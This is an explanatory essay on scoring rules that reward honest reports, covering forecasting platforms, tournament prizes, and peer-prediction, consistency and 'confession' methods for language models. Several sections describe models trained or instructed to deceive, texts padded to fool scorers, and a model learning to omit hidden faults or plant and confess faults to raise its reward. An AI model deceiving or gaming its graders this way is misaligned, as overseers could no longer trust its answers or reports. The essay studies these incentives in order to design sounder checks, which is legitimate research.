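Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely state a threshold in their questions. A model could therefore do well when the rubric is stated and still guess instead of abstaining in ordinary use. Stating a rubric can greatly change a model's behavior. When GPT-5-mini was told that only right answers would earn credit, its abstentions fell from 63.2% to 1.5%. Its share of right answers rose by only 6 points, while wrong answers rose by 56. Developers should therefore also test models without a stated rubric, and choose a penalty for wrong answers that fits the intended use.

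Sorting replies into right, wrong and abstaining is also crude, because it treats a slightly wrong date like a dangerous medical error and has no category for a reply such as "I would guess 1962". The preprint suggests judging a model by whether its answers and abstentions fit each stated threshold. This avoids interpreting the model's wording but still ignores the size of errors.

The effective penalty also depends on the grader. Many benchmarks use model judges, which sometimes accept wrong answers, especially long ones. If a judge accepts 30% of wrong answers, a penalty of 3 makes answering worthwhile above 64% confidence instead of 75%.

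Kalai and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6, which uses a "net score" that gives 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. This sets the confidence threshold for answering at 50% on every question. They consider the score better than plain accuracy, but its threshold too low for some uses and too high for others.

### A forecasting score that rewarded exaggeration

Questions on forecasting platforms usually resolve, so a platform can use a strictly proper score. In *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, Sempere and Lawsen (2021) examined the major platforms and found an improper score on Good Judgment Open and on CSET-Foretell, which used the same software.

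These platforms averaged a forecaster's daily Brier scores and multiplied the average by her participation rate, which is the share of the question's days on which she had a forecast in place. If the event happened early, the question closed, and only the days up to then counted. Suppose a question asks whether a minister will resign within a year. There is a 10% chance that he will resign after two weeks, and otherwise he will stay. A forecaster reports x for the first two weeks and 0 after that. If he resigns, those two weeks are the whole question, and her loss is (1 − x)². If he stays, they are only 2 weeks out of 52. Her expected loss is

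0.1 · (1 − x)² + 0.9 · (2/52) · x²

This is lowest at about x = 0.74, although she believes 0.1. Exaggerating lowers her expected loss from 0.081 to 0.026.

A platform can fix this by weighting each day by its share of the question's scheduled length, even if the question closes early. Both terms then have weight 2/52, and her best report is 0.1 again. Metaculus, another large platform, already did this in 2021 and, according to its *Scores FAQ*, still does. A correct forecast there can therefore earn a small score when a question resolves early.

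Good Judgment Inc. told Sempere and Lawsen that it had known about the flaw and had raised it during the forecasting tournament run by IARPA, a research agency of the American intelligence services, but that other participants voted against a correction. The company's private platform for its best forecasters used a proper score. As of August 2023, its public site, Good Judgment Open, still multiplied scores by the participation rate and still closed most questions once the event happened, according to the site's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*. The FAQ defined the rate as a share of "possible days", so the flaw remained if those days ended when the question closed.

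Sempere and Lawsen also found incentives that would exist even if the score for each question were proper. A forecaster judged by her average Brier score can improve it by skipping hard questions. If her average is 0.16, she should skip every question whose probability is between 20% and 80%, even if she knows the exact probability. Good Judgment Open's leaderboards avoid this by adding up her differences from the median forecaster and counting skipped questions as zero. On Metaculus, the crowd's forecast is usually better than most individuals' forecasts, so people could earn points by copying it. Metaculus now hides the crowd's forecast at the start of many tournament questions.

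### Prizes for the top places

A prize for the top scorer can remove the incentive for honest reporting that a proper scoring rule creates. Suppose Ann and Ben are competing for a prize that goes to whoever has the lower total Brier loss, and one question remains. Both believe the event has a 70% chance of happening, and Ben reports 0.7. His loss on this question will be 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't.

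If Ann is behind by 0.05, an honest report of 0.7 can't win, because she would get the same loss as Ben on this question. If she reports 0.85, she wins whenever the event happens, so she has a 70% chance of the prize. If she is behind by 0.10, she can't catch up when the event happens, because even a perfect forecast would gain her only 0.09. She should then report 0.6 or less, which wins if the event doesn't happen and so gives her a 30% chance. Her best report depends on how far behind she is, and it isn't 0.7 in either case.

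Sempere and Lawsen simulated larger contests. In one, a forecaster who knew the true distribution for each of five questions competed with 30 others. Her chance of finishing in the top three was 13.5% if she reported honestly, 16.2% if she distorted one forecast and 17.3% if she distorted two. In another, with ten yes-or-no questions, skilled forecasters who moved their most uncertain forecast to 0% or 100% at random were the most likely to reach the top five. Equally skilled forecasters who reported honestly did worse than unskilled ones.

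Adding questions reduces this effect because luck matters less, but Sempere and Lawsen still found it in a simulated contest with 30 questions and 100 participants. The exact figures depend on the skills they assumed for the other contestants. They recommended holding a lottery in which each forecaster's score determines her number of tickets.

Metaculus changed how it divides tournament prizes in March 2024. It now adds up each forecaster's Peer scores, which compare her logarithmic score with everyone else's, and divides the money in proportion to the squares of these totals. Anyone with a negative total gets nothing. *Introducing Simpler Fairer Tournament Scores* gives an example with 30 questions, in which one forecaster scores 40 on every question, a second scores 40 on each of the last 15, and a third scores 10 on every question. The formula would give them about $762, $190 and $48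 of a $1,000 pool. Prizes previously grew exponentially with the score, and Metaculus expected the change to make it much rarer for one person to win more than 90% of the money.

Metaculus calls the new method "essentially proper" for tournaments with enough independent questions, and the number of questions matters a great deal. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has a 60% chance, everyone else reports 50%, and her prize is a small part of the pool. We calculate that if she already has 1,000 points, her best report is about 61%. If she has only 100, it is 99.9%, the highest Metaculus allows, because a bad result can't push her prize below zero and a good one nearly triples it. In *New Tournament Scoring*, Metaculus says it considered making prizes proportional to total scores instead of their squares. That would reduce this distortion, but squaring gives people more reason to forecast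 early and on every question.

Rank still matters apart from prize money. Metaculus awards medals to top tournament finishers, as *Metaculus Introduces New Forecast Scores, New Leaderboard* describes, and Good Judgment recruits its "superforecasters" largely for their accuracy, drawing them in 2021 from the top 2% of its public site. A forecaster who wants a medal or a job more than a small prize has a reason to gamble, even if the prize money rewards honesty.

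### How much the incentives change behavior

The published rules establish which reports score best, but how much people and models respond to that incentive is harder to tell. Sempere and Lawsen looked at a Good Judgment Open question about whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office by April 2021. The crowd's forecast started too high and fell later, as the flawed score would encourage. They doubted that forecasters had done this on purpose, though people may learn from their scores without noticing. One question is weak evidence, and the crowd may have just misjudged Thai politics.

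Some forecasters have said that competing for points influenced their behavior. A leading participant on CSET-Foretell explained one of his forecasts by saying that he would earn many points soon if the event happened, but could lose them only years later, when he would no longer care. Another forecaster said that he commented less on Metaculus because sharing information helped his rivals. The top ten forecasters there typically commented on a small share of their questions. Metaculus has since tried paying for comments. According to *The Metaculus Cup Series Is Live*, part of each $5,000 tournament prize goes to the ten best comments.

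For language models, the causal claim is harder to test. Kalai and colleagues prove that some hallucinations arise while a model is learning to predict text, before anyone grades its answers. In a simplified setting, the share of facts such a model gets wrong is at least roughly the share that appear exactly once in its training data. They argue that later training doesn't remove these errors because answers are graded on accuracy. Developers publish their results on benchmarks graded this way, and three of the four authors have worked at OpenAI, so they probably know how developers choose models. But the article has no data on those choices.

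GPT-5-mini is evidence that developers can resist the incentive to train models to guess. It abstained on most SimpleQA questions without being told of any penalty, and OpenAI evidently accepted the resulting loss of accuracy. Comparing it with o4-mini doesn't isolate the effect of grading, because the two models differ in many other ways. To measure that effect, a researcher would have to train the same model once on accuracy alone and once with a penalty for errors, then compare how often each version guesses.

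## Testing language models with the answers withheld

Researchers can't check whether a score computed without outcomes rewards the truth unless they eventually learn the outcomes. They therefore test these scores on questions with known answers, withholding the answers while they score the reports or train a model on the scores. Afterwards, they use the answers to see whether truer reports scored higher.

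A score that fails this test is unlikely to work on harder questions, but one that passes may still fail on questions with no known answer. Language models learned from text in which people had already answered the test questions, so models that agree on such a question are usually right. On an open question they may agree because they learned the same mistake, and the test can't show how often that happens. Researchers can also use the withheld answers to find a setup that works, which they can't do for open questions.

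### One model's answer as a clue to another's

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply to language models the method of Schoenebeck and Yu, in which a source's answer helps an expert predict a target's answer. Several participant models answer the same question. A separate expert model, which can be much smaller, estimates the probability of the target's answer with and without seeing the source's answer. The source earns

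log P(target's answer | source's answer) − log P(target's answer)

If the source's answer raises the expert's probability from 0.2 to 0.5, the source earns 0.92. If it lowers the probability to 0.1, the source loses 0.69. Each participant serves as both source and target, and its score is the total it earns as source over all targets and experts.

The prompt shows the expert three earlier questions with answers from two students, Alice and Bob, from which the expert can learn how Alice's answers relate to Bob's. It then shows the new question with Alice's answer. Qiu and colleagues compute the probability that the expert assigns, word by word, to Bob's actual answer. The answers are long and consist mostly of reasoning, so the reasoning affects the score much more than the final answer does.

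The first of Qiu and colleagues' two theorems assumes that all participants and experts share a prior. Honest answers are then an equilibrium, as they are with people, and no other equilibrium gives a participant a higher expected score. The theorem makes the same claim for experts, but the proof covers only participants, and the claim about experts is false. Experts, like the human expert in the original method, would do best if all participants gave the same predictable answer. The experiments avoid this problem because the experts don't learn.

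Models trained on different data don't share a prior, so the second theorem lets the priors differ. It assumes that the priors of all participants and experts are independent draws from one population. Let I₀ limit how strongly two participants' answers can be related, and let L₀ limit how far two priors can disagree about the probability of an answer (both on a logarithmic scale). Let |A| be the number of possible answers. With probability 1 − δ, no participant can expect to gain more than ε by lying if the numbers of participants and experts are both at least

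16 · (I₀ + L₀)/ε · ln((I₀ + L₀)/ε + |A|/δ)

With many experts, participants no longer gain from a lie that exploits one expert's odd beliefs. But the theorem requires large pools. If I₀ + L₀ is 2, ε is 0.1 and δ is 0.05, a question with four options needs about 1,470 participants and as many experts. If answers can be any text of up to 1,023 characters, it needs 1.6 million of each. One passage in the proof has ε² where the theorem has ε, and using ε² would multiply these figures by at least ten. Qiu and colleagues mostly used four participants and one expert. Their theorem gives a reason to expect larger pools to work better, but it guarantees nothing useful at the size they tested.

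Both theorems cover only one lying model at a time. They also assume that this model can change only its own answer and cannot add a feature that other models will share, such as the colon in a paper's title.

### Undoing deceptive training

In their main experiment, Qiu and colleagues lowered a model's accuracy and then tried to restore it without using any correct answers. They first trained Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers. To collect data for restoring its accuracy, they had four copies of Llama-3.1-8B answer questions and instructed one of them to deceive. The expert was SmolLM-135M, which has 135 million parameters, about a sixtieth of Llama-3.1-8B's 8 billion.

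Qiu and colleagues used a set of 37,079 questions in 85 subject areas, including mathematics, law and medicine. They turned multiple-choice questions into open ones, trained on half of the set and tested on the other half. For each question, they paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one. They then trained the damaged model on 120,000 such pairs with direct preference optimization, which makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the other.

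The training restored most of the lost accuracy. It worked better than the same training on pairs chosen by a model judge, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters, about 50 times as many as the expert.

Qiu and colleagues conclude that the score withstands optimization pressure, but this experiment applied little. They fixed the answers and their scores before training, so the model couldn't use scores on its own new answers to discover texts that help the expert's predictions without being true. The selection was also mild. Each preferred answer was the best of four, three of which came from copies that hadn't been told to deceive, so the score only had to rank ordinary answers above deliberately false ones.

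Undamaged models changed little under the same training. Their honest answers may already score close to the maximum, or the training may have been too weak to change the models much. A researcher could distinguish these explanations by repeating the cycle many times, with the model writing new answers after each update, and tracking both the score and the accuracy measured against the withheld answers. If the score kept rising while accuracy fell, Goodhart's law would apply to this metric too.

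### Small experts and small judges

Qiu and colleagues also tested whether the peer scores could distinguish honest from deceptive copies of the same model. For comparison, a model judge graded each answer from 1 to 10. When the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times the judge's size, the judge's grades predicted honesty worse than random guessing. The peer scores still worked when the participants were more than 100 times the expert's size, and they generally worked better as the size gap grew.

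Qiu and colleagues explain this surprising result by comparing the expert to a juror. A capable juror can work out the case without much help, so testimony makes little difference, but a less capable juror depends on the informant, so honest testimony helps a lot and false testimony hurts a lot. This widens the gap between the scores of honest and deceptive sources.

The pattern isn't smooth, though. When the participants were copies of Qwen2.5-7B, the honest copy outscored the deceptive one on 80% of the questions with a 0.5-billion-parameter expert and on 77% with a 1.5-billion one. The figure fell to 44%, worse than chance, with a 3-billion expert and rose to 74% with a 7-billion one.

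An honest answer can also be wrong, so Qiu and colleagues measured how well each score correlates with whether an answer was right. The table gives the correlations for participants with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. The consistency method is a simpler alternative.

| Parameters of the expert or judge | Peer prediction | Consistency | Model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.135 billion | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
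| 0.36 billion | 0.10 | −0.02 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | 0.08 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.15 | 0.24 |

Peer prediction did best with small experts, but with the 7-billion-parameter expert, wrong answers tended to score higher than right ones. Its best correlation with correctness was only 0.19. Qiu and colleagues attribute the low correlations to comparing a continuous score with a right-or-wrong label. That explains only a small part of the gap from a perfect correlation of 1, since a normally distributed score that perfectly separated equal numbers of right and wrong answers would have a correlation of 0.80.

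The overall correlation rises to 0.50 when Qiu and colleagues average scores and accuracy over whole subject areas. It is 0.80 in mathematics, 0.82 in biology and 0.75 in physics, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Qiu and colleagues suspect that the method is better at catching deception in science and engineering because models' priors differ less there. If so, the method is weakest on disputed questions, where priors differ and people most need it.

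The result can change sign depending on the expert and the subject, so a developer has to choose the expert carefully. Qiu and colleagues suggest testing several on a small set of questions with known answers and keeping the best. Combining experts also helped, at least when they weighted each one in inverse proportion to its size. But an expert chosen on mathematics questions could rank answers backward in another subject, and the developer wouldn't find out on questions without known answers.

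### When most participants deceive

The results also depend on how many models in the pool are deceptive. With four copies of Llama-3.1-8B and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive copies scored lower than honest ones when only one of the four was deceptive, but higher when at least two were. With a 0.36-billion-parameter expert, honest copies still scored higher when two were deceptive, but the results were mixed when three were.

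Qiu and colleagues also asked how a participant's score would change if it alone switched from honesty to deception. With the small expert, switching lowered the score on average in every mix, even with three deceivers. This second comparison measures the incentive the theorem describes. The repair experiment instead chose its training pairs by ranking answers within a pool, so a pool with many deceivers and a large expert would have trained the model to deceive.

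Honest answers may simply resemble one another and outnumber the others. To rule this out, Qiu and colleagues repeated the test with three honest and three deceptive participants from three model families. They also used a model that had learned to mislead people during ordinary training on human feedback, without being told to deceive. Small experts again did better in both tests.

### Measuring what two texts share

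Other researchers apply the same idea to writing that has no single right answer. The peer prediction method of Miller and colleagues requires the designer to know how one person's report relates to another's. *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to estimate this relationship for written reviews. A reviewer's score is the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to another review of the same paper after reading hers. Lu, Xu and colleagues prove that careful, honest reviewing is approximately an equilibrium if the model's estimates are accurate enough.

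Reviews can also help predict each other because they share a writing style or repeat the paper's abstract. Lu and colleagues therefore first have a model rewrite all reviews in a standard form. In a second version of the method, the model is also given the abstract, so a review scores higher only if it adds something to the abstract.

The tests used 911 reviews of 300 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2020, when AI-written reviews were rare, and nearly 200,000 Yelp restaurant reviews. Deleting every other sentence of a review lowered scores, as did replacing it with a review of something else. On the conference papers, human reviews scored highest on average, followed by GPT-4's and then GPT-3.5's. Showing the scoring model the paper's abstract widened the gap between human and AI reviews.

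*Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard* (Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues, 2024) turns this method into GEM, a measure for comparing language models. GEM subtracts the probability of the other review without the candidate's review, as Qiu and colleagues do. GEM-S also takes the abstract into account. The paper first compares both measures with a teacher's grades for about 180 student reviews of project proposals. The rank correlation with the grades was 0.43 for GEM and 0.48 for GEM-S, but 0.54 for GPT-4o when it was simply asked to grade the reviews.

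Xu and colleagues found that the simple grader was easier to fool. They altered reviews of 300 conference papers and measured the change in the average score in standard deviations.

| Change to the review | GPT-4o as grader | GEM | GEM-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every other sentence deleted | −1.29 | −0.40 | −0.41 |
| Deleted sentences replaced by GPT-4o | −0.42 | −0.31 | −0.21 |
| New review written from the abstract alone | +0.72 | −0.19 | −0.57 |
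| Reworded by GPT-4o | +0.19 | −0.06 | −0.05 |
| Meaningless sentences added | +0.11 | −0.06 | −0.07 |

The grader penalized missing sentences more than GEM did, but it also gave higher grades to a review by a model that had read only the abstract and to reviews with empty additions. So GEM agreed with the teacher less than the grader did on unmanipulated reviews, but it was more robust to the manipulations that Xu and colleagues tried.

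The designer also has to choose which shared information to ignore. Several large models outscored the average human reviewer under both GEM and GEM-S. When Xu and colleagues also discounted the strengths and weaknesses that the papers' authors had stated themselves, human reviewers scored highest. They suspect that human reviewers leave out points the authors have already made.

### Asking whether two texts have the same source

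*Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* (Robertson and Koyejo, 2025) measures shared information without word probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide. A model sees two texts and judges whether both come from the same source, such as the same article. The score is the share of same-source pairs that the model recognizes plus the share of different-source pairs that it rejects, minus 1. If it recognizes 90% of the same-source pairs and rejects 80% of the different-source pairs, the score is 0.7. Guessing gives 0 on average.

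This score estimates a measure of information that can't exceed 1. Robertson and Koyejo prefer a bounded measure because of a theorem that limits how much Shannon information a finite sample can establish. Unless we assume something about how the texts vary, no estimator can reliably certify more than about 13 units from 100 pairs, or about 22 from 10,000. For the bounded measure, the limit is close to 1 even with very few pairs. The disadvantage of the bounded measure is that once a text contains enough to identify its source, further accurate detail doesn't raise the score.

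Robertson and Koyejo had GPT-4o-mini translate, summarize or review texts from ten collections under about 30 different instructions. Some instructions asked for faithful work, and others for a different style, distortions or little effort. The researchers then measured how often a pair of faithful texts scored higher than a pair of one faithful and one distorted or careless text. This frequency is the area under the curve (AUC), and guessing gives 0.5. Across three information measures and nine collections of translations and summaries, the AUC was between 0.64 and 0.77. For peer reviews, it was between 0.42 and 0.54. The same-source score usually did best, and in nine of the ten collections it beat a model judge that could see the source.

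They also disguised summaries of Reddit posts in four ways: changing the case of every fifth letter, adding tags, padding the text with the letter X, and inserting a repeated pattern. The AUC of the same-source score fell from 0.77 to between 0.71 and 0.76. The AUC of a judge given the source fell from 0.66 to 0.54 in the worst case, although the tags and the padding barely affected it. A judge without the source was at chance on the disguised summaries, but it could barely tell good summaries from bad ones before the changes.

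All four disguises raised the same-source scores slightly. Training a model on this score would therefore reward adding such patterns, even though the score still separated good texts from bad ones in the test. Robertson and Koyejo didn't test the obvious stronger attack, in which a model fills its text with whatever details help match it to other texts about the same source.

Some of Robertson and Koyejo's own examples suggest that this attack would work. On a set of news articles, faithful summaries scored 0.70, human-written summaries 0.64, and summaries rewritten as conspiracy theories 0.62. A conspiracy theory about an article still names the people and places in it. Among peer reviews, faithful ones scored 0.90, ones that misstated the paper's results 0.89, and human-written ones 0.82. Robertson and Koyejo acknowledge that the score measures shared information, not correctness, and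 recommend using it alongside other judgments.

### Shared mistakes

Language models can also check one another's answers directly. *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which one model proposes answers and three others label them right or wrong. The three checkers earn rewards under Kong's determinant rule, which compares their labels over eight questions at a time. Over ten rounds, each checker shifts its label probabilities toward higher rewards, while its weights stay fixed. The method then uses the majority label to choose which answer to accept.

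| Test | Majority before (% right) | Best single checker before | Majority after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 84.2 | 90.4 | 91.8 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 70.7 | 82.9 | 87.0 |
| MMLU (many academic subjects) | 50.8 | 62.7 | 70.7 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 9.2 | 17.4 | 22.5 |

The final majority beat the best single checker by 1 to 8 percentage points. Two of the checkers had been much weaker than the third on the first three tests, but afterwards all three performed about equally well. Even the improved result on GPQA is below the 25% that random guessing would give with four options per question. Rewarding agreement can elicit knowledge the models contain, but it can't make up for much missing knowledge.

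Chen and colleagues prove that the checkers converge to honest labels if their strategies stay close to honest ones throughout and the rewards are well behaved near honest strategies. The proof doesn't cover checkers that start elsewhere, for example by giving every answer the same label. Chen and colleagues also assume that the checkers' judgments are independent conditional on the true answer, and argue that this holds because each checker runs separately.

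Running models separately makes the random part of their answers independent, but it doesn't remove shared mistakes. Models from different companies learn from much of the same public text, and some learn from one another's outputs. In this experiment, one checker was the same Qwen model that proposed the answers, and a second was a Qwen model retrained on another model's outputs.

Shared mistakes can raise models' rewards. Suppose two models answer yes-or-no questions, half with the true answer yes and half with the true answer no, and each model is wrong on 20% of each kind. If their errors are independent, they agree 68% of the time and earn 0.18 each under the rule of Dasgupta and Ghosh. If they make exactly the same errors, they always agree and earn 0.50 each, although they are no more accurate. If one of them then learns all the right answers, it agrees with the other 80% of the time,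 so its reward falls from 0.50 to 0.30.

More generally, if both models are wrong on a fraction w of the questions, they agree on a fraction 0.6 + 2w. Correcting every error lowers a model's reward if w is above 0.1, that is, if more than half of its errors are on questions the other model also gets wrong. This threshold of one half holds whenever the two models have the same error rate.

Shared errors therefore don't give a model a reason to misreport its judgment, because the error is part of the judgment, but they can give it a reason not to improve that judgment. Adding models helps less than it seems to, because a thousand copies of one model count as only one draw from the population of priors in the second theorem of Qiu and colleagues. Xu and colleagues address the same problem in their benchmark by requiring some original writing by people. If GPT-4o wrote all the reference reviews,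 it might unfairly receive the highest score.

### Consistency with oneself

A developer could instead compare a model's reports with each other, without a second model. The simplest way is to reward agreement between repeated answers or between a model's two roles as author and checker. Chen and colleagues tested an earlier method of the second kind, the consensus game of Jacob and coauthors. On each of the four tests, its accuracy differed by less than 2 points from that of picking the answer to which the models assigned the highest probability. Chen and colleagues point out that the two roles can agree on a false answer.

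Forecasts allow stricter checks, because probabilities have to obey rules. Suppose a model gives an event a 70% chance and its opposite a 50% chance. They can't both be right, since they should add up to 100%. If we lower each by 10 points, to 60% and 40%, the combined Brier loss falls from 0.34 to 0.32 if the event happens and from 0.74 to 0.72 if it doesn't. The correction lowers the loss whatever the outcome, so a developer can be sure it helps without learning the answer.

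This works only if the developer moves the forecasts to the nearest consistent pair, which a reward for consistency doesn't require. The model could also become consistent by reporting 50% for both, which raises the loss from 0.34 to 0.50 if the event happens. It could even report 0% and 100%, which are also consistent. Under heavy optimization, a consistency reward favors any probabilities that obey the rules, including the rules that link related questions, even if they don't match the actual world.

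Internal Coherence Maximization, a method from 2025, searches for a set of labels that don't contradict each other and that the model can predict well from one another. A developer can then train on those labels instead of human ones. The labels will tend to be true if truth is the most regular pattern that the model can find in the examples.

But other patterns can be just as regular. Suppose a developer wants to know which of 1,000 technical arguments are sound, and the model can't reliably recognize soundness. If each argument is labeled sound whenever most readers would accept it, the labels are easy to predict from one another. They also pass a contradiction check on pairs of opposing claims if readers accept exactly one claim from each pair. Searching harder for predictable labels would then produce labels that follow popular opinion more closely. Popular opinion is usually right on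 questions with known answers, so success on those questions is weak evidence that the method has found truth.

### Rewarding admissions

OpenAI has worked on another approach, called confessions, in which the model answers and then writes a separate report on what is wrong with its answer or how it broke the instructions. A model judge scores only whether this report is honest, so a confession can earn the full reward even if the answer is bad. Judging a confession is easier than ordinary grading, because checking a reported fault usually takes less skill than finding it.

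Suppose a model's answer has a fault, and its confession gets a reward of 1 if the judge considers it honest and 0 otherwise. If the confession reports the fault, the judge confirms it with probability v. If the confession omits the fault, the judge finds it anyway with probability d. The expected reward is v for reporting the fault and 1 − d for omitting it, so reporting has the higher expected reward only if v + d is greater than 1. With v = 0.95 and d = 0.10, the expected reward is 0.95 for reporting and 0.90 for omitting. If the fault is so well hidden that the judge finds it only 2% of the time, the expected reward for omitting it rises to 0.98. Training hard on this reward would then teach the model to report the faults that a judge might find and omit the best-hidden ones.

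A developer could raise the reward for a confirmed admission, say from 1 to 1.5. Admitting the hidden fault would then earn 1.43 on average. But a flawless answer with an honest report earns at most 1, so the model would gain by putting a fault into its answer and then confessing it. Pęski and Stewart's subjects could gain in the same way by giving a wrong answer on purpose. To prevent this, the developer can use the confession reward to train only the confessions, and train the answers on a separate reward. Both rewards still change the same weights, so the developer should test whether the answers get worse. With the higher reward, the model would also gain by confessing to faults that don't exist if the judge accepts more than two thirds of these false confessions.

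Confessions can reveal only faults that the model can recognize. A model that shares a misconception with every other model can honestly report that it sees nothing wrong. The method is better suited to shortcuts and broken instructions, because the model has evidence of these that the judge lacks. A developer can estimate v and d by planting faults in answers and checking how often the judge confirms or finds them. She can plant only faults that she can think of, so her estimate of d is probably too high for faults that only the model would notice.
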